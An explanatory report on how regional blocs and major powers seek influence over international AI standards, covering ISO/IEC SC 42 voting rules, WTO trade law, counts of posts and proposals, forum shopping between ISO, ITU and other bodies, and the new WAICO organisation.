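# How regional blocs gain influence in international AI standard-setting bodies

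## Who writes international AI standards and why blocs want a say

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. It may define a term, describe how to measure a system's accuracy, or list the steps a company should take to manage a risk. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also writes them, as do several bodies run by engineers and companies.

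Countries, companies and individuals hold the votes in these organisations. A regional bloc is a group of states that coordinates its policy by law, like the European Union (EU), or by agreement, like the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Blocs usually have no vote of their own, but they try to shape the texts by coordinating their members' votes, supplying experts and committee officers, and tying their own laws to standards. This effort is worthwhile only because of how a standard can be used after publication.

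### How a voluntary document acquires force

A legislature can copy a standard into a regulation or cite it by number. It can also accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with the law, as the EU does with its harmonised standards. Public buyers can write a standard into a tender, which shuts out any bidder that does not meet it. A private buyer, such as a bank buying a credit-scoring model, may require the vendor to follow a given standard, and a vendor that ignores it is in breach of contract.

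AI standards can also take effect through certification. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to keep control of its AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) recommends it to certification firms and to the accreditation bodies that assess them. A customer can therefore trigger a chain of checks by asking a supplier for a 42001 certificate, without any legislation.

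### The bodies and their voting members

ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies. ISO admits one organisation per country, typically the one most representative of standardisation there. Companies and individuals cannot be members. Only full members vote. Correspondent members observe, and subscriber members, typically from smaller economies, keep up with the work without taking part in it. Many national standards bodies are part of government or mandated by it, and others are private-sector organisations, according to ISO's manual for members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR are all private.

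ISO and IEC work together on information technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1. Its subcommittee on AI, SC 42, first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO lists ANSI as the subcommittee's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. SC 42's business plan of September 2025 lists 49 participating and 26 observing members. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 48 participating members, probably because the count was made on a different date. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. About a third of the member countries are now developing nations.

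Under the Directives, Part 1, the common procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), each country has one vote in a joint committee. A participating member, or P-member, must use its vote. If it fails to vote on a draft at one of the main stages, or misses two meetings in a row and has no expert taking part in the work, it receives a reminder. If it doesn't give a satisfactory answer, it becomes an observing member, or O-member, which receives documents and may comment and attend meetings. National bodies outside the committee can still vote on the enquiry draft and the final draft, so countries that took no part in writing a standard can help approve or reject it.

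Working groups write the standards. SC 42 has five of its own, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods, and it shares others with committees in fields such as software testing and health informatics. The committee appoints a convenor to lead each group for a term of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. National bodies choose most of the experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity, and the group decides by consensus rather than by national vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that more than 800 experts take part in SC 42's work and that about 250 people attend a plenary meeting, half of them online.

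The secretariat is the national body that administers the committee. It prepares and circulates drafts, handles comments, draws up agendas and nominates the chair. ISO/IEC require the secretariat, the chair and the convenors to set aside any national position, and the chair has no vote. These rules limit their influence, but whoever draws up an agenda still has some say over what the members discuss and when. SC 42 should get a new chair soon, because one person may chair a committee for at most nine years and Diab has held the post since the committee was founded. ANSI will nominate the successor, and the P-members of JTC 1 will vote on the nomination. The rules encourage ANSI to consider candidates from other countries.

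ITU is an intergovernmental body with, by its own count, 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. Companies can contribute to the technical work of its standardisation sector, ITU-T, but only governments have a formal vote.

States matter much less in other bodies. In the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, either individuals or companies vote on a draft, depending on the project. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, has no formal members or votes. Anyone may join a working group, and the group's chairs judge whether the participants have reached "rough consensus".

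Europe has three official standards bodies. CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC, are federations of national bodies from the EU states and several neighbours, including Norway and the United Kingdom. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU. The committee writes the standards that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested to support the EU AI Act. The third body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), has companies, public authorities and research organisations as direct members, including some from outside Europe.

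### Why the EU has no vote in ISO or IEC

Membership belongs to countries, each represented by one organisation, so the EU cannot be a member. The standards bodies of its 27 member states can each join a committee and cast a vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 25 participating members (P-members) for its May 2026 plenary. Ten were from EU states, and the EU itself was not listed. The African Union and ASEAN are in the same position.

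No single authority controls these ten votes out of 25, though they would form a powerful bloc if one did. The Commission has no power to tell a private association such as DIN how to vote. The Directives also make each national body responsible for settling its position by consulting the interests in its own country, which may differ between a state with large software exporters and one that mainly buys software. Proxy voting is forbidden, so a small national body that lacks the staff for a committee cannot have a larger neighbour vote on its behalf.

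EU institutions can participate in SC 42 without a vote by applying to become a "liaison", as other organisations can. ISO lists the European Commission as a category A liaison of SC 42 and the European Parliament as a category C liaison. A category A liaison can attend meetings, propose new projects and appoint experts to working groups, where they may serve as convenors, and the committee must treat its comments like those of a national body. A category C liaison takes part only in a specific working group and cannot lead it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also in category A, has already proposed a project that is now in SC 42's work programme. The Commission could do the same, but national bodies would have to vote to approve the project.

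### How trade law gives standards weight

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the EU in its own right, have accepted the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which aims to keep product rules from becoming disguised protection. Under Article 2.4, a country that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation if the standard exists or is close to completion. The country may depart from the standard where it would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* gives examples of such objectives, including national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. The list is open, so protecting fundamental rights, a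 central concern of the EU AI Act, might also qualify even though it is not listed.

Article 2.5 also encourages governments to follow international standards. If a regulation pursues one of the listed objectives and follows a relevant international standard, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can rebut this. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) points out that governments still have some flexibility in which standard they choose and how they use it, and that this has caused friction in WTO committees, negotiations and disputes.

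A dispute about tinned fish shows what the duty can do. A 1989 regulation prevented Peruvian exporters from selling their fish, *Sardinops sagax*, as "sardines" in the European Communities, as the EU was then known in the WTO. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, later set a standard that in effect allowed the name for Peru's species as well. Peru began a WTO case in March 2001. According to Horn and Weiler, in *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines*, the panel decided the case entirely on Article 2.4, and Peru won. The Europeans lost another point on appeal that matters to anyone on a standards committee. The Appellate Body held that a standard from a recognised body counts under the agreement even if the body did not adopt it by consensus, according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. The European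 regulation was therefore judged against a standard that was set after it and did not need consensus.

Much then depends on which documents count as international standards. The WTO's TBT committee agreed six principles in 2000 and, as the International Trade Centre's *International standards* records, reconfirmed them in 2009: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the concerns of developing countries. The principles name no organisation, and two sources with an interest in the answer read them differently. *International Standards & trade agreements* (2018), published by World Standards Cooperation, the partnership between ISO, IEC and ITU, claims that standards from all three qualify because their membership is open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. Weiss (2016), writing for ASTM International, an American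 standards organisation, reads the principles as a test of how a standard is developed, regardless of which body develops it. That reading would include standards from bodies such as ASTM and IEEE, where companies and individuals do the work and blocs have no national delegations to coordinate.

The Appellate Body applied the principles in 2012, in a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna. Mexico relied on a standard from an international dolphin conservation programme. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, explains that the standard failed because the body behind it was not open to all WTO members. A purely European standard from JTC 21 would probably fail too, because CEN and CENELEC do not open full membership to national bodies from every country. A bloc that wants its text to have this effect in trade law has good reason to take it to ISO, IEC or ITU.

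*ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law* (Fontanelli, 2011) rejects the common claim that the WTO has made international standards binding. It argues that a country may have to justify rules stricter than a standard recommends, but has little to fear under WTO rules if it regulates less. If this is right, a bloc with strict AI laws takes an interest in standards committees largely to protect those laws, since a weak international standard could expose them to challenge and a strong one would not oblige anyone else to tighten theirs. It is also unclear how much of AI the TBT Agreement covers, because it applies to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service.

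### What blocs stand to gain or lose

Market access is the most tangible interest. An exporter whose product meets an international standard can hope to sell it in many countries after one set of tests, and if a foreign government refuses the product, the exporter's own government can cite the standard at the WTO. Standards also affect compliance costs. A standard often codifies what some companies already do, so those companies change little while their competitors rewrite documentation, repeat tests and pay for new audits. For a region with few large AI developers, a standard modelled on a very large company's internal processes can be expensive even if nobody objects to its aims.

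Values enter standards through definitions and choices about what to measure. For example, SC 42's technical specification on the treatment of "unwanted bias" in machine learning requires someone to decide which bias is unwanted. The committee has accepted such questions as part of its work since its first meeting, in Beijing, when it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme. ISO's management board approved the decision. Governments that disagree about privacy, surveillance or discrimination therefore have reason to argue over documents that look purely technical.

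Security is the remaining interest, and it has grown as models have become more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or resists doing. If a government makes a model's release depend on an evaluation, whoever writes the test method has a large say in which dangerous abilities the developer must look for. Countries that buy their models from abroad have few ways other than helping to write that method to get their own concerns included.

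## Measuring who has influence now

Researchers can measure a bloc's influence by counting its memberships, its registered experts, the posts its people hold, the proposals they make, the proposals that reach publication, and the laws and companies that use the published standards. Memberships are the easiest to count but reveal the least about influence. Use in law and business reveals the most, though it is the hardest to count and even a widely used standard may owe nothing to the bloc. Much of the research concerns China, but the same measures work for the EU or any other group of states.

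### Memberships and experts

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) counts participating memberships (P-memberships) using two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and other institutional data. China belonged to 465 ISO committees and subcommittees at the start of the period and 763 in 2024, more than any major Western country. At the IEC it belonged to 195 of 216, about level with Germany and France. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) puts China's ISO total at 668 in 2021, third behind the United Kingdom and Germany.

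These totals are a poor measure of effort, since a country that sends one person to a committee scores the same as one that sends five. Iran added 149 ISO participation positions between 2017 and 2024, and the United States Studies Centre could not establish why. A vote also carries less weight as a committee grows. SC 42 had 22 P-members on an early list and 49 by September 2025, so China's one vote fell from about 4.5% of the total to 2%.

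The number of registered experts is a closer measure of who does the work. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from the office of a European standardisation expert seconded to China, describes a December 2025 meeting of the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. It reports that over 100 Chinese experts have registered with SC 42, across its five working groups, six joint working groups and two temporary groups. SC 42 has more than 800 experts in all, so roughly one in eight is Chinese.

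Registration doesn't show who attends, who writes text or who pays. The United States Studies Centre gives the example of an American company with staff in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney. Such a company could pay for experts in several national delegations. A count by country would credit its Frankfurt employee to Germany, and so to Europe, without showing the link to the company.

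### Posts

China held 21 secretariats and convenorships at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre. It overtook Japan, France and the United Kingdom between 2019 and 2022 and now ranks third. At the IEC, where the Centre counts only secretariats, China went from 6 in 2012 to 15 in 2024, which puts it sixth. Germany had 38 and the United States 27.

The ISO total combines two rather different jobs. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study commissioned by the US government from a defence contractor's subsidiary, separates them:

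| ISO posts | China, Dec 2012 | China, Dec 2021 | United States, Dec 2012 | United States, Dec 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariats | 51 | 71 | 119 | 98 |
| Convenorships | 75 | 226 | 534 | 421 |
| Total | 126 | 297 | 653 | 519 |

Convenorships made up 151 of the 171 posts China added, so most of its growth was in the groups that draft standards. The United States lost 134 posts over the same period but still held far more than China. Small differences between such counts mean little. For China's ISO secretariats in 2021, Exovera gives 68 in one place and 71 in another, and Sheehan and Feldgoise give 69.

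All these totals weight posts equally, so a convenorship in the ISO committee that deals with sewing needles counts as much as one in SC 42. A country can also have plenty of relevant expertise and few posts. India ranked third in the world for science and engineering articles in 2022, yet in 2024 it held only 24 ISO posts and no IEC secretariats.

It is also unclear how far a government or a company can choose who gets a post. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) tested whether people become chairs because of their employer or their own record. They collected 310,685 attendance records from the IETF and 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. For each vacancy in an existing group, they compared the person appointed with others who had attended in the previous year.

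Experience was the main predictor of appointment. At 3GPP, each extra working group meeting a person had attended in the previous year multiplied the odds of appointment by about 1.8. Working for one of the five most active companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) seemed to help too, but at 3GPP this advantage was no longer statistically significant after controlling for individual experience and patents. It persisted at the IETF, even though participants there are supposed to speak for themselves rather than for an employer. Qualcomm and Intel have helped fund the research centre where Baron works.

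Chairs at 3GPP had attended 113 earlier meetings on average, compared with 57 for attendees in general. If SC 42 is similar, a bloc that wants more convenors has to send the same people to meetings for years. But neither body in the study works through national delegations, so nationality may matter more in SC 42.

### SC 42's posts, and Europe as one actor or many

The next table lists the chair and secretariat of SC 42, as published by ISO, and the three working group posts that SESEC attributes to China. WG 2 deals with data and WG 5 with computational methods. The last column uses an early list from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 of its 22 P-members at the time. The European Economic Area (EEA) consists of the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

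| Country or bloc | SC 42 posts | Number of posts | P-members on the early list |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Convenor of WG 2; convenor and secretary of WG 5 | 3 | 1 |
| United States | Chair; secretariat | 2 | 1 |
| EU (27 current members) | None of these five | 0 | 11 |
| Other EEA states | None of these five | 0 | 0 |
| All other countries | None of these five | 0 | 9 |

The table leaves out the convenors of WG 1, WG 3 and WG 4, any of whom could be European, so Europe may have more posts than the zero shown. China has the most posts, but the United States has the two that cover the whole committee. The EU states had far more votes than either country because they made up half of the P-members, while China and the United States had one vote each.

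Counting the EU as one actor also changes the ranking for ISO as a whole. In 2021 China was sixth by number of secretariats, behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise. In the combined ranking, the EU comes first and China moves up to fifth, because Germany and France become a single entry. Germany had at least as many secretariats as the United States, which had 98, and France had more than China's 69, so those two countries alone gave the EU more than 165.

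Baron and Kanevskaia grouped people by region rather than country. In their figures for 2014 to 2017, Europe had a larger share of chairs than of attendees at both 3GPP and the IETF. At 3GPP, people living in Europe made up 34% of attendees and 59% of chairs, while people living in China made up 19% and 8%. At the IETF, Europe had 25% of attendees and 30% of chairs, and China had 9% and 4%. North Americans held the most IETF chairs, at 61%.

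Classifying people by residence may understate the influence of Chinese companies, though. Baron and Kanevskaia point out in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* that Huawei has recruited far more people with experience of standards bodies than any other company. An engineer in Sweden who leaves Ericsson for Huawei still counts as European. Chinese participants as a whole hold fewer chairs than their attendance would suggest, but Huawei, like other large companies, holds more.

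Europe should count as one actor if its national bodies vote together. If they disagree, their votes may cancel out, and adding them up would exaggerate Europe's power. Adding up posts makes less sense than adding up votes, since chairs and convenors are supposed to be neutral. The total number of posts shows how many experienced people Europe has in the standard-setting bodies, but not whether they work together.

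### Proposals and published standards

Proposals are a more direct measure, because a committee can only adopt an idea after someone has submitted it in writing. ITU keeps the best public records. Its members submit "contributions" to ITU-T study groups, which range from drafts of new standards to definitions and corrections. Exovera found that Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 29% of contributions in 2012 and 53% in 2021, while the American share stayed at around 10%.

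The Chinese government has encouraged large numbers of submissions. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan to any organisation that helped write an international standard. Exovera also reports that government bodies encourage participants to split their submissions, which raises the count without adding content. Experts from other countries have complained about large numbers of weak Chinese proposals. A rise in Chinese proposals therefore partly reflects the subsidy.

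At ITU, counting only proposals that end in publication removes very few of the weak ones. Of the 2,766 work items in progress at ITU-T between 2017 and 2022, only two ended as "not approved", although members discontinued others or carried them over to a later period. Approval is more demanding at ISO, but according to Exovera, ISO does not publish who wrote a standard, which country proposed it or how members voted. Researchers have to piece together authorship from press reports and committee web pages.

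Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports a claim by China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) that the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards. SAMR is the ministry-level agency that contains China's national standards body. It says it led 29 foundational standards itself, in areas such as data governance and trustworthiness, and "coordinated" the work of 15 technical standards bodies on the other 49, which cover uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The figure is self-reported and hard to check. The article doesn't list the standards, name the organisations that issued them, or make clear whether all of them are finished.

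SESEC gives a much smaller number for SC 42 and names each document. By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published documents and were leading five unfinished ones. Only two of the six published documents are full international standards, one on data quality and one on the architecture of knowledge engineering. Two are technical specifications, which are more provisional, and two are technical reports, which contain information rather than requirements.

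The two counts could both be accurate. SAMR's total may include standards from ITU, IEEE and other ISO or IEC committees, and the sectoral ones would mostly come from outside SC 42. Much also depends on the meaning of "lead". A country might claim to lead a standard because it proposed the project, or because it supplied the editor or the convenor of the group that wrote it. Different countries could do these things for the same document, and each could then claim it. SAMR also cites guidance on the risks of generative AI, which it calls the first international standards proposal in that area. This seems to be one of the five documents that SESEC lists as unfinished, so SAMR may be counting drafts.

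### Use in law and business

No central register lists the laws and companies that rely on a standard. A researcher would have to search regulations, public tenders, contracts and certificates country by country, and contracts are usually private. The results would also arrive late, since regulators and companies may take years to adopt a standard after publication.

The bloc that leads the drafting of a standard may not be the one that uses it. At the meeting that SESEC attended, the Chinese committee discussed a national standard on generative AI risks. The standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, had also contributed to the Chinese-led SC 42 document on the same subject. They planned to borrow that document's framework, but one of them said its technical content was unlikely to be directly applicable in China. Many of the experts present wanted to publish the national version before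 the international one was ready. China may therefore lead an international text that it does not adopt at home. Europe, by contrast, has adopted a data-quality standard whose drafting China led.

Even complete data on the use of a standard would not show which countries had shaped it. If every bank in Africa adopted ISO/IEC 42001, for example, this would show only that the standard mattered.

### Does China dominate?

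The claim that China controls international standard-setting is strongest for ITU. Chinese experts submitted most of the contributions there, and between 2017 and 2021 they were rapporteurs or associate rapporteurs, who lead work on a topic, for 56 of ITU-T's 81 topics. Exovera argues that the content of China's contributions matters as much as their volume. In many new fields, Chinese participants arrived early and drafted the terminology, roadmaps and reference architectures that later standards build on.

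Exovera's best example comes from JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. In 2013 China proposed a study group on smart cities, and JTC 1 set one up with a Chinese convenor and secretary. In 2015 JTC 1 replaced it with a permanent working group, whose convenors and secretaries had all been Chinese up to the time of Exovera's study. China clearly influenced the agenda, because it proposed the work and then led it, but the episode doesn't show whether the resulting standards favour China.

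Sheehan and Feldgoise think posts and proposals are poor evidence of control, because committees must accept proposals by consensus and companies can ignore a bad standard after it is published. They reviewed 15 submissions to a US government inquiry into Chinese influence, all from private organisations based in the United States, mostly industry associations. One submission described a case of undue influence, and two others asserted that the problem existed. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise in private that manipulation was rare. But in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants at two telecommunications meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal.

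This evidence is fairly thin. Fifteen submissions are a small sample, they did not focus on AI, and Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington. The point about voluntary use is also weaker for AI than for most technologies, because companies cannot ignore a standard that a law relies on. Sheehan and Feldgoise also warn that China can push a domestic standard through ITU and then require foreign companies to follow it in China as an "international" one. They add that whoever writes an early draft often has an outsized effect on the final text, and that Chinese state support helps companies write good drafts.

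Still, China doesn't appear to dominate ISO or IEC. Members of the OECD, most of them wealthy democracies, held 84% of ISO's secretariats and convenorships in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre. Countries outside both the OECD and China held 4.5%, which leaves China with about 11.5%. The Centre also found that China had fewer posts than its output of patents and scientific articles would predict, while European countries generally had more. Both are rough measures of innovation, and subsidies may inflate China's figures. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) likewise found Chinese representation far from disproportionate.

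China is a major participant in SC 42, with a strong position in data and computational methods, but one expert in eight, two convenorships and 11 documents do not amount to control of the committee. Europe's larger totals across ISO are no better evidence of control. Counting posts can also understate a bloc's power, because a table of convenors leaves out other means of influence. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, argue that the EU has robust ways to intervene in technical standard-setting despite its reputation for lagging behind its rivals, though using them might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

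### What would show that a bloc changed a text

To show influence, a researcher has to compare the published standard with what the committee would probably have written without the bloc. The best starting point is a request that the bloc wrote down before the meeting. Suppose EU states agree to ask that developers be required to report failed safety tests. The researcher would check whether the draft already contained this requirement, which national bodies asked for it in their comments, how the working group responded, and whether the wording appeared in the published standard.

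Researchers then need to rule out other explanations. If the United States and the largest developers wanted the same requirement as the EU, its adoption is little evidence of EU influence. The evidence is much stronger if other members opposed the requirement at first and the final text follows the EU's wording rather than a competing proposal. Interviews with the opponents would help, since they have little reason to exaggerate the EU's success. A requirement that the committee removed because of European objections should also count as evidence, even though it does not appear in the published standard.

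Outsiders can rarely track what happens to the changes a bloc requests, because ISO's records are closed to them and ITU reserves the full text of contributions for members. But national standards bodies receive the drafts and comments of the committees they belong to. A bloc whose members pooled these records could log each change it requested, who opposed it and whether it was adopted. The log would need to include failed requests. It would also need to separate contested changes from corrections that everyone accepted, because a bloc could have a high success rate from spelling corrections alone and still have very little influence.

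## Choosing which standards body to work in

A bloc that wants to propose an AI standard must first choose a standards body. It needs one whose rules give weight to what the bloc has, whether that is votes, engineers or companies, and whose texts governments and companies will use. A body may meet only one of these requirements. For example, a group of small states might get a text approved at ITU fairly easily and then find that no large developer follows it.

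The table compares the main options. Fees and times are approximate.

| Body | Who decides | Cost of taking part | Time to publication | Standing under WTO rules | Whom the rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National bodies, one vote each | Staff time and travel; some national bodies charge their experts | About three years | Strong | Blocs with many member states and enough experts to fill working groups |
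| ITU-T | Governments, nearly always by consensus | Companies pay from about 32,000 Swiss francs a year | One to three years, of which approval may take only two months | Strong | Governments, including those with few AI companies |
| IEEE | Individuals or companies, depending on the project | Membership fees, higher for companies | Two to four years | Disputed | Companies and experts with time to spare |
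| IETF | Nobody votes; chairs judge "rough consensus" | Free online; fees and travel for meetings | Often three years or more | Disputed | Engineers whose employers pay them to take part |
| ETSI | Members, or national bodies if the European Commission requested the standard | Annual fee that rises with a company's turnover | About a year for a specification, longer for a full European standard | Weak, because it is regional | European members and large companies |
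| Industry consortia | Member companies | From nothing to six figures a year | Often months | Usually weak | The founding companies |

The fastest bodies tend to have the weakest standing in trade law, but a text can move from one body to another. The British government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, which issued a specification based on it that April and later a full European standard. Consortia can submit finished texts to ISO/IEC's joint committee for a vote. The Linux Foundation did this with SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021. A bloc could therefore develop a text in a fast body and then take it to a more widely recognised one, though the second body may ask for changes.

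### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking a proposal to the body most likely to accept it. Each bloc's share of the membership explains much of it. EU states hold 40% of the participating memberships in ISO/IEC JTC 1 but make up 14% of ITU's members. Africa's 54 states make up 28% of ITU's members, but most of them have no vote in SC 42, JTC 1's AI subcommittee. On votes alone, the EU should prefer ISO/IEC and the African Union should prefer ITU.

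Votes matter less at ITU than these figures suggest, because its study groups try to reach consensus and a determined minority can hold up a proposal. This happened with "New IP", probably the best-known case of forum shopping in recent internet standards.

In September 2019 Huawei asked ITU-T's advisory group to start work on a new set of network protocols. China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supported the request. Huawei argued that the Internet Protocol (IP), the set of rules for addressing data and moving it between networks, could not support future uses such as holographic calls, which would require guaranteed delivery times. It also argued that the network itself should provide more of the security. Huawei wanted ITU-T to design the new system from the top down during the next four-year study period.

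Huawei's engineers were already very active in the IETF, which maintains the existing protocols. But they would have had to persuade other engineers there that those protocols could not be extended, and the Chinese government's support would have carried no formal weight. That support counted at ITU, where Chinese organisations already submitted a large share of the proposals.

The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not meet these needs, and warned that a parallel effort would duplicate work and make networks less compatible. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also objected. The *Financial Times* reported that month that Russia supported the design, while Britain, Sweden and the United States feared it would split the internet and give state-run providers closer control over users.

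Taking New IP to ITU-T, a friendlier body, got the proposal a hearing, but critics could oppose it there too. Neither ITU-T's study groups nor its March 2022 assembly agreed to take on the work, and ITU-T never adopted the proposal. Huawei and its partners have since promoted related ideas under other names, such as "IPv6+".

A Chinese-led effort on AI testing has got further. In March 2025 ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is leading a push to turn the recommendation into a worldwide testing system. In July 2026 ITU also launched a focus group on embodied AI, such as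 robots, under Chinese leadership. Another new ITU group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has backing from Huawei and China Mobile but also from the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

A bloc might want to take part in the ITU work because CAICT, which leads it, has already treated political content as a matter of model safety. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a safety benchmark that CAICT issued separately from F.748.44. One of the benchmark's categories covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. F.748.44 need not contain anything similar.

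Western companies seem to have paid little attention to ITU. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs ITU-T's security study group, complained at the July summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. According to *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (Wang Kai, 2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet, he has also called China the group's largest partner and said that Europeans want to become more involved. A bloc that stays away from ITU because it prefers ISO/IEC leaves others to draft ITU's standards.

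### What the United States, China and the EU prefer

The United States prefers bodies that industry leads. In 2024 the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a plan for global engagement on AI standards, under which the private sector would lead and government experts would contribute to the work and help other countries take part. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more hostile to intergovernmental bodies. It lists ITU among organisations with AI governance proposals, and criticises too many of these efforts as burdensome, in conflict with American values or influenced by Chinese companies. But it also directs officials to use the American position in standards bodies to counter that influence.

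This preference suits the United States because most leading AI developers are American and can send their own engineers to industry-led bodies. At ITU, the United States has one vote out of 194. The government can also spread American standards outside standards bodies. *Two Symphonies, One World* cites an analysis by Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, who finds that the Action Plan promotes these standards through exports of American infrastructure. A country that buys American chips, cloud services and models would probably adopt the technical conventions that come with them. Wong and Fedasiuk think the preference for industry-led bodies is short-sighted, because China gains influence in the forums that Washington avoids.

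China favours the UN system, where its government can speak for its companies and developing countries have most of the votes. Working there also fits China's claim to speak for countries that had little part in writing earlier rules. China is also heavily involved in ISO and IEC, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 names both alongside ITU as places to develop standards. Wong and Fedasiuk cite Chinese government figures of 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, many related to AI and the internet, though they too note doubts about what the number of proposals shows.

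The EU prefers ISO and IEC because it has many votes there and because their texts can become European standards. Its standardisation law of 2012 recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international standards bodies. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC standards or develop texts with them in parallel. A European expert's work in SC 42 can therefore end up in a European standard. The EU has no comparable route for IETF or consortium texts. It can approve them for use in public purchasing, but they do not automatically become European standards. This puts the EU at a disadvantage where companies settle technical questions among themselves.

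### Founding a new body

A state that dislikes all the existing bodies can set up its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. They included Russia, Brazil, South Africa and most members of ASEAN (Magliveras, 2026). Eight more signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 12 August China counted 38 founders. None belongs to the EU or the G7.

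The treaty gives WAICO a vague role in standards. According to Magliveras, one of its functions is to "align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Members could do this by writing standards, agreeing which existing ones to use, or agreeing how to vote at ISO and ITU. The Council makes the decisions, and each state has one vote in it. If the Council can't reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, and a quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted.

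WAICO could therefore approve a text quickly, but it has no obvious group to write one. Sytnik points out in *The Intellectual Majority* that it has only a Council and a secretariat, with no permanent body of independent scientific experts. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, so this criticism comes from within a member state. The Council may create subsidiary bodies, which could eventually include a technical committee.

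WAICO does not appear to have done any standards work so far. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, listed different priorities: training and capacity building, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that some members welcomed the idea, but mentions no plan to write standards.

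The organisation is also very new. Its treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government had accepted it by 18 November, according to Kazakov's *Agreement Adopted on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two.

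A WAICO standard might struggle to gain recognition in trade law. In the WTO's tuna dispute, Mexico's standard failed the openness test because countries could join the body behind it only if existing parties agreed to invite them. WAICO is open to all states, but its Council must approve each application. WAICO may count as open if approval is a formality, but it would be vulnerable to the same objection if the Council turned countries away.

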